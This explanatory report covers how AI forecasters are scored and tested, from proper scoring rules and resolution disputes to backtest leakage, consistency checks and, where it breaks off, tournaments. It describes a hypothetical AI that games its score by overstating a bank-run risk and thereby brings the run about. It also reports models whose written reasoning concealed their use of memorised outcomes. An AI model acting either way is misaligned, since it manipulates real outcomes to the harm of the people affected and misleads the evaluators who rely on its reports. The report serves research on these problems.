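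Those two numbers also show the lottery's drawback, which is that it barely favours accuracy. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. The questions must be independent, and honesty is guaranteed only if the forecasters also believe they are.

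### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The proof also treats the probability q as fixed, whatever the forecaster reports. John McCarthy made this explicit in 1956 by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption is safe for forecasts of rain, but a widely read forecast about a bank can affect what happens to the bank.

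Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers react by withdrawing money or leaving it in. If the AI publishes p, the actual probability of a run becomes:

> f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

In the bank-run example, a forecast is honest if it is still right after readers have reacted to it. Only three forecasts meet this test, 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected score is 0.054, the best available. An AI that optimized only its score would therefore overstate the danger and nearly guarantee a run, even though an honest forecast of 10% would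 have kept the risk at 10%.

When a forecast influences the outcome, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one, because the Brier score is better when the outcome is more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With two possible outcomes and the Brier score, if raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the real probability by one, the best-scoring forecast can be off by up to five points.

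For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make this error arbitrarily small. However, under these rules the score depends much more on accuracy at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might become careful about probabilities near two thirds and careless about those near a half. No proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a similar two-outcome model and constructs a simple class of rules under which forecasters do not benefit from manipulation.

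Another repair changes the training procedure instead of the formula. The forecaster publishes a probability, developers observe how often the event then happens, and they adjust the forecaster towards that frequency without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this procedure settles on an honest forecast. They also show that prediction markets end up close to an honest forecast when no trader has much weight.

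More than one forecast can be honest, and the starting point can determine which one the procedure reaches. In the bank example, if the forecaster starts at 20%, the actual probability of a run is 15.8%, so the forecast moves there and continues down towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, it drifts up towards 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the second makes a bank run nine times as likely as the first does.

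## Writing questions that the world can settle, and settling them

All of these formulas need a 1 or a 0 for each claim. A person or program assigns that value using the resolution criteria, the written rule for what evidence will count and which answer it gives. If the criteria are loose, a good forecaster can get a bad score.

### How a plain question fails

"Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?" looks clear. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, use it as an example of a question that needs more work, because it leaves "meet" undefined. The two presidents might join the same video call, or pass each other in a corridor at a summit. The question also lacks a start date, a time zone and a source. A version that a stranger could settle might read:

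> Between 15 October and 31 December 2025 (UTC), will Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky speak to each other in the same room? Video calls do not count. Reports by Reuters, AP or the New York Times will settle the question. If none of them has reported such a conversation by 7 January 2026, the answer is no.

Thresholds need the same care, since "at least 50%" and "more than 50%" give different answers when the figure comes out at exactly 50%.

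The source also has to exist when the question is due to be settled. Bosse and colleagues warn against asking whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion according to a report by a firm such as Gartner or McKinsey. The firm may publish no such report, leave out that figure, or publish too late. Regularly published statistics are safer, but they can be interrupted. One of the researchers' questions became unanswerable when a US government shutdown halted the data collection.

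Criteria should also specify when the evidence must appear. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders wagered more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. Polymarket's wording counted a leader's death as being out, while its rival Kalshi had a separate rule for death. Days after the deadline, Polymarket still had not paid anyone, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). Polymarket's rule relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", and traders disagreed about whether the reports published on 28 February amounted to one, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

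Sometimes an event only partly fits a question's terms. In January 2026, US special forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, and Polymarket had to decide whether this was an invasion. Quartz reports that its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket ruled that the raid did not qualify, although President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. The contract defined "invade", but the definition depended on intention, which observers can only infer.

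### Did Cardi B perform?

In February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared in the Super Bowl halftime show. Bets on who would perform had totaled $47.3 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket, according to CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*. Fortune (2026) reports that she danced to the music, but it was unclear whether she was singing along.

Kalshi's full rules excluded celebrities who danced in the background without visibly singing or playing an instrument, according to the newsletter Event Horizon. Kalshi therefore had a definition, but the footage didn't clearly show whether she met it. Kalshi settled the bets at the last traded price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no", and a trader complained to the federal regulator.

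Polymarket's original rule required only that she "performs live and in person". Front Office Sports (2026) reports that Polymarket at some point added a note that taking part without singing would count. Polymarket settled the question as "yes", and that result stood after some traders disputed it, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

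Suppose a model had given her performance a 90% chance. Its Brier score would be 0.01 under Polymarket's answer and 0.81 if Kalshi had settled on "no". If an evaluator treated Kalshi's 26 cents as the outcome, the score would be 0.41, but that would measure the model's agreement with traders. An evaluator would do better to annul the question and leave it out of the average. But unusual outcomes are the most likely to make a question's wording ambiguous, so annulling questions may let a forecaster who is bad at foreseeing such outcomes avoid the penalty.

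When traders dispute an answer, Polymarket hands the decision to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote in secret. Those who vote against the majority pay a penalty, which is meant to discourage obviously false answers, according to DL News. But when a question is ambiguous, the penalty gives voters a reason to guess how others will vote. Critics also worry that large token holders could collude with bettors. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a $242 million market in 2025 on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit first settled as "yes" and then, after nine days of disputes, as "no".

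### From 2,500 seeds to 1,499 questions

Writing careful questions takes people a long time, so Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had language models do it. In the autumn of 2025, their system wrote questions whose answers would be known by the end of that year.

The system starts from a seed, a text that suggests a subject, because models that chose their own subjects repeated themselves or picked topics too broad to settle. The seeds were 2,000 news articles and 500 analyses of large US companies' future revenue. A model with web access then proposed up to seven rough questions from each seed, for a total of 14,073. In earlier trials without web access, models invented sources and asked whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026.

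A second agent refined each rough question by adding definitions, dates, background and a source. Three verifier agents then graded each question. One judged whether more research would improve a forecast, another whether informed readers would agree on the answer, and the third whether an AI agent could find that answer unaided. A question needed the top grade from all three. Another agent made quick forecasts to catch questions with an obvious answer, but so few forecasts were below 2% or above 98% that the researchers kept those questions. Finally, the system grouped similar questions and a model removed duplicates. About one draft in nine survived, leaving 1,499 questions.

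This design relies on the idea that checking a question is much easier than writing one. Some weak questions still pass the checks. Expert forecasters who rated 149 questions accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

### Three resolvers and a tiebreaker

In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They were told to read the criteria literally and to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 made the final decision on those. The system settled 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled five.

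An expert then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. The system had made four errors. It had settled one question as "yes" that should have been "no", settled another as "no" that should have been "yes", and answered two that should have been annulled. It had annulled only one of the three questions that should have been. The shutdown had stopped data collection for one of those three, and the permitted sources did not publish the required figures for the other two.

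The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to trust a search snippet without checking whether the criteria allowed its source. One question was whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website by the end of December. Gemini looked at the current page and accepted its "last updated" date. Claude either recognised that this was not proof or found archived copies from the right period.

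The hardest questions required searching a database or showing that something obscure had not happened. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the United States did not attack Greenland, since an attack would have been widely reported, but it is poor evidence about whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong. The answer to 71% of the questions was "no", so a resolver that answers "no" whenever it finds nothing can look more reliable than it is.

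Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions should have been annulled and that 4.9% of the system's verdicts are wrong. They started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, so 3 in 100 became 4 in 102, or 3.9%. If that rate is right, about 58 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, but the system scored more than 50 of them.

The researchers compare their 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, where people write the questions. The sample is too small to show that the system does better, because the 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4% includes 8%. The system's questions also stayed open for about three months at most, while some Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their sources more time to disappear.

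The questions did separate stronger forecasters from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Predicting the base rate of 29% for every question would have scored about 0.21.

### What a 5% error rate does to a 99% forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to claims that are true 99% of the time, and the judge reverses 5% of verdicts at random. The share of claims that the judge calls true is then:

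> 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941

Here are the expected scores for that forecaster and for two who state less confidence in the same claims:

| Stated probability | Brier, perfect judge | Brier, 5% reversed | Logarithmic, perfect judge | Logarithmic, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.281 |
| 94% | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.235 |

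The honest forecast of 99% scores best under both formulas when the judge is perfect, but worst when the judge is faulty, slightly behind even the 90% forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasting the true probability of the judge's verdict. With the faulty judge that probability is 94.1%, so forecasters score better by understating their confidence. Judging errors matter much less for forecasts near 50%. For claims that are true 60% of the time, the best forecast under the faulty judge is 59%.

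Bosse and colleagues' system probably does less damage than this, because only two of its four errors were reversals. If it reverses 2% of verdicts, a forecaster would score best by reporting 97% for the 99% claims. Evaluators can look for errors by rechecking the verdicts that surprised confident forecasters. They should also recheck a random sample of the other verdicts, because correcting only the surprising ones would favour whoever was most confident.

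### Data series, news and planned experiments

The easiest questions to write come from templates. A program takes a series such as daily temperatures or share prices and generates questions about whether a later value will exceed some threshold. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, gets some of its questions this way. These questions are easy to settle because the data provider publishes the answers, but many of them depend on the same events. Some also leave little room for skill. For example, option prices already imply a forecast of a share's price that is hard to beat.

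News articles offer more variety. A question writer can start from an article about a future event, as Bosse and colleagues did, or turn a report of a past event into a question. The second method supplies the answer immediately but risks leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster.

Planned experiments are another source of questions. Many researchers register a plan before a trial, stating what they will do and measure, and their later paper supplies the answers. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) collected 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. One question asks by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes will change the chance that a visitor buys something.

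The models extracted 14,103 questions, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a reported result, and the main analysis scores 1,459 from 36 papers. Most questions dropped out because of what the papers reported, so the remaining ones may differ from the rest in ways that affect the scores. Bosse and colleagues, by contrast, discarded their weak drafts before anyone knew the outcome.

The models forecast the effects without web access. Vivalt expressed each effect in standard deviations to put different outcomes on the same scale. If test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, for example, an error of 0.05 standard deviations is 5 points. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average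 and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of results fell inside the range, while GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65%.

These results may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and because some results might have leaked before publication. However, the forecasts still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best.

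### Conditional questions

Almost all of Vivalt's trials assigned people or groups to treatments at random, so the questions were about what a policy causes. Outside trials, forecasters usually have to rely on conditional questions instead, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If the Democrats lose, evaluators have to void the question. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, evaluators need about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores.

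Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question that a voter cares about. Suppose voters tend to choose the Democrats when the economy is already weak, and the winner has no effect on it:

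| Economy before the vote | Chance of this | Democrats win | Bad economy afterwards, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

In 100 such elections, the Democrats win 60 and a bad economy follows 28 of those wins, or 47%. They lose 40, and a bad economy follows 12 of those losses, or 30%. Forecasts of 47% and 30% are therefore correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the Democrats damage the economy.

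One remedy is to forecast each row separately, which shows that the winner makes no difference. Ten background factors with two values each give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies showing how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the test could show whether models can tell a conditional question from a causal one.

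### Distant questions

A question about 2035 takes years to score, and its criteria can become outdated before then. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). A question written in 2015 that depended on the Clay prize would still be open, while one that required a verified proof would have settled as "yes".

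Forecasters had also expected the proof much later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that they still put it at 2035 only a week before. Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found superforecasters among those who had underestimated it most. These errors share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than independent errors would be.

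Longer predictions in prose can also be scored if someone splits them into claims. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), the technical claims in one such scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Without resolution criteria, though, a reader has to decide afterwards what each sentence predicted.

### Does this push questions toward the trivial?

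When no source will settle a claim, a question writer can substitute an event that a source will record. Bosse and colleagues suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is easier to define than "war", but a naval blockade without missile fire would not count, even though it could matter just as much.

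Their instructions somewhat encouraged this drift. The researchers told the refining agent to stay close to the original question if it could, but to put clarity and uncertainty first, even if that meant changing a threshold. They also wanted a person to be able to settle the question in about ten minutes. Interest and usefulness for decisions were secondary aims.

Some of the resulting questions are narrow, such as whether a decision at the COP30 climate summit would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". Many others concern whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always "no". But the set also includes questions about nuclear inspections in Iran, drug approvals and the release of hostages in Gaza, which hardly seem trivial. The set seems skewed more toward near-term events that an official body or a major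 newspaper will record than toward trivial ones.

Narrow questions can also help forecast broader ones. For each of 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent first write and forecast three to five narrower ones. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was given these forecasts, though the gain could be due to chance. The researchers could check whether the narrower questions helped because the broader ones could also be settled from sources. When no source will settle a claim, someone has to judge how well a substitute, such as the missile count, represents it.

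## Testing forecasters before the outcome is known

Live tournaments can't score forecasts until the outcomes are known, which can take months or years. Developers who want to compare this week's models can use two faster methods. A backtest asks a forecaster about events that have already happened, as if it did not know the outcomes. A consistency check compares a forecaster's probabilities with each other, so it needs no outcomes.

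### How the answer gets into a backtest

A backtest is a poor measure of forecasting skill if information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of this leakage.

The outcome may have appeared in the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as advice to users, not as a guarantee. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model described their meeting in San Francisco on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, because weights fixed by then can't contain information about later events.

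Search results can also leak the answer. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but older pages may have been updated since then. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021. The results included a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. On another question, a timeline of the US-Iran conflict up to 2025 revealed the answer by listing no war.

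Even an unchanged old page can help reveal later events, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, including an explanation of the Electoral College. Few people would have linked the date to that subject before January 2021.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a time traveller from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. The same problem arises if a backtest in 2025 includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have known by 2025 is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues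 had settled early in this way. In the PROPHET benchmark, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew when the test took place. Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which they could have verified either answer by the date of the test.

### How much leakage improves scores

El Lahib and colleagues ran date-filtered searches for about 390 questions from Metaculus and had a language model rate the pages. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer directly for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

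The model gpt-oss-120b then forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the difference shows the worst-case effect of leakage, not the average effect.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, could compare leaky results with what a forecaster would really have found. In September 2026 they recorded what four commercial search services returned for open questions from prediction markets. After the questions settled, they took 60 of them and repeated searches from just before the outcome, using the date filters that three of the services offered. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the old and the new results:

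| Search results | Questions whose leaked results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row comes mostly from facts that were already public and from mistakes by the model that judged leakage. Exa's filter removed every page it dated too late but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. The improvement with Serper, which returns Google results, may be due to chance. Market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions, so a developer who trusted the Exa backtest would think Gemini easily beat the market.

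### Asking a model to forget

Leakage from training is harder to measure, because nobody can remove a fact from a model's memory and run the test again. Some evaluators instead tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, with 201 questions settled before every model's training cutoff and 276 settled after every cutoff. The models averaged a Brier score of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24, so the newer questions were barely harder. Telling the models to ignore everything after 2022 closed only 48% of the gap.

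Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the imposed date.

However, this comparison can make legitimate knowledge look like leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out that a model has better background knowledge about the months near its cutoff, and that this knowledge grows stale. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so the data could not contain the outcomes. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 relative to the human crowd. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator can't separate leakage from this effect using only forecasts and outcomes, even with more questions.

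Some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured may therefore come from legitimate knowledge. But they also found that scores worsened abruptly around each model's cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Background knowledge should go stale gradually, so the abrupt change suggests that the models remembered outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie measured leakage directly by planting outcomes in training data. They trained two copies of one Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens, except that invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. A single report per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. On questions for which the researchers planted no outcome, the two copies scored almost the same.

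Their model of the effect explains why partial memories matter so much. It assumes that leakage pulls an honest forecast some fraction w of the way to the outcome:

> leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome
>
> improvement in Brier score = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no leaked information would give 30% to an event that then happened. Its Brier score would be 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, the score drops to 0.12, so moving halfway brings three quarters of the possible improvement. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on surprising outcomes. In the planted test, 64 reports improved scores by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth, although the formula predicted an even larger effect on the hardest.

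### Do the corrections work?

The simplest correction is to have a second model read each search result and discard any that state later facts. *OracleProto* (2026) does this, but in an audit of 10,000 results that had passed its filter, 1.37% still leaked later facts. If a forecaster read 15 results per question and leaks were independent, about 19% of questions would still have at least one leak.

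Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check whether a forecaster's reasoning relies on information published after the forecast's cutoff date. Their system, TimeSPEC, splits the reasoning into claims, looks up when each became public, and searches again if any came after the cutoff. It then makes the final forecast from the question and the approved claims. They also estimate how much each claim influenced the forecast, and use this to calculate the share of influential reasoning that relied on leaked information. For Qwen3.5-35B with date-filtered search, TimeSPEC lowered this share from 13.1% to 1.8%, while the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The share fell similarly for two other models.

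The small loss of accuracy could mean that the leaked claims had contributed little, or that the model still used memorized outcomes without writing them down, as the models in Li and colleagues' test seem to have done. TimeSPEC can't rule out the second explanation, because the model that writes the final forecast has the same memory as before.

Zhang and Stadie try to correct the score for leakage. One of their methods looks for a sudden drop in performance at the model's training cutoff, and another compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. If the estimated leakage is 0.03, for example, the evaluator adds 0.03 to the measured Brier score.

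In the planted test, the first method found leakage at the right date but overestimated its size. It measured a drop of 0.052, but the leaked outcomes had improved scores on the affected questions by an average of only 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" in general. This made its later forecasts worse and increased the measured drop.

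Among leading models, these methods found significant leakage only in GPT-5.5. Its advantage over archived live forecasts from related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 questions came from before that date. A comparison with models from other companies found a smaller drop that may be due to chance. For most of the other models, the tests could easily have missed leakage of 0.05 or more, so those results don't establish that the backtests are clean.

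Frozen search results avoid much of this guesswork. Tao and colleagues store everything that a search service returns while a question is open, then give it to forecasters after the outcome is known. Every model reads the same evidence, with nothing from after the question closed. Changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference among the four main models when they read the same results. But frozen results can't prevent a model from having learned an outcome in training, so each batch of questions is safe only for models released before it opened, and evaluators have to keep collecting new batches.

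### A bet that the forecaster always loses

A consistency check needs no past outcomes, so leakage is less of a problem. Suppose a model gives 60% to "The Fed will raise its target range in December" and, in a separate conversation, 55% to "The Fed will not raise its target range in December". Exactly one of these will be true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%.

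If the probabilities are treated as prices, the error guarantees a loss. The model's fair price is then $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the Fed raises rates, and $0.55 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.15, pays out $1 whatever the Fed does, and keeps $0.15. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a "Dutch book", and the philosopher and statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

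Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this into a measure. They imagine a market that starts at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves a claim's price from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is:

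> −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With probabilities of 60% and 55%, the violation is 0.023, which the trader earns by moving the prices to 52.6% and 47.4% so that they add up to 100%. As with the logarithmic score, errors near 0% or 100% count for more. Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to ten points too many, and 89% and 1% add up to ten points too few, but the violation is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The researchers count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

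Nine other checks use the same idea. Two wordings of one question should get the same probability, for example, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. In a conditional check, the forecaster gives the probability of a rate rise, of a recession if rates rise, and of both together. If the first two are 50% and 60%, the third has to be 30%.

### Does inconsistency predict bad forecasts?

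Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on language models from 2024, with and without written reasoning, and compared the violations with Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation between a model's average violation and its Brier score was 0.62 on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. With a second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

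Individual checks varied widely in how well they predicted accuracy. The conditional check did very well, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check reached 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent models tended to forecast worse. Better models are also better at many things. Their error rate on MMLU's college questions, which don't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. Consistency predicted accuracy better than the MMLU error rate did, but the sample of models was small.

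Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, each in a separate session, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. By this measure, the 60% and 55% above would lose 7.5 cents. The models' average losses ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Their Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.91. The stock returns may have been in some models' training data, which would make those models both more accurate and more consistent, but the narrow range of Brier scores suggests that none had memorized much.

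Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent model, but irrelevant remarks such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" could increase its losses about tenfold. When all 14 questions were in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. To test whether separate users get compatible answers, an evaluator should therefore ask each question in a separate session.

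### Does enforcing consistency improve forecasts?

If inconsistent models forecast worse, correcting the inconsistency might help. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, then adjusts both answers to make them consistent, and can repeat the process. They also tried it with paraphrases and with a check on conditional probabilities. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program enforced, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

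This may seem surprising, because a mathematical result guarantees an improvement. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a version of it: moving a set of inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones lowers their total squared error whatever happens. For 60% and 55%, the nearest consistent pair is 52.5% and 47.5%:

| | Squared errors before | Total | Squared errors after | Total |
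|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed raises rates | 0.160 + 0.3025 | 0.4625 | 0.2256 + 0.2256 | 0.4513 |
| It does not | 0.360 + 0.2025 | 0.5625 | 0.2756 + 0.2756 | 0.5513 |

The total falls by just 0.011 either way, and the guarantee covers only the pair. If the Fed raises rates, the forecast for that event gets worse, falling from 60% to 52.5%, so someone who scores only the original question may see no benefit.

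Training on outcomes doesn't reliably make forecasters consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training Qwen3-8B on outcomes reduced its consistency violations by 15% overall but increased violations on the negation check by 46%.

### Consistent and wrong

A failed check proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but a forecaster can pass and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against them, although anyone who did so on an ordinary day would make one.

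A forecaster can also pass seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase, without using any knowledge, by answering 50% to every question. It fails the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities, because half of 50% is 25%, not the 50% it answers. These two checks were among the best predictors of accuracy, so an evaluator who relies on only a few checks should probably include them.

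The danger grows when developers train models to be consistent. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a program that searched for profitable bets. Losses on negated claims fell by about 99%, but half of the training runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy also rewarded calibration. In a later experiment, a larger model became almost fully consistent but was also almost maximally confident on most claims, so part of its apparent improvement came from unjustified certainty.

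A forecaster who only reports base rates can pass a full set of consistency checks, and can also be perfectly calibrated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is consistent, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster is just as consistent but knows more. Its Brier score is better, 0.0085 against 0.0099, but nobody can calculate those scores until the cardinals have voted.

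## Forecasting tournaments with AI entrants

Forecasting tournaments collect answers before anyone knows the outcome, so no entrant can have memorized it or found it with a search. Since 2024, two tournaments have compared AI systems with expert human forecasters: ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched the experts on both. How much that means depends on who the experts were, what kinds of questions they answered, and how much the AI systems relied on market prices.

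### How ForecastBench works

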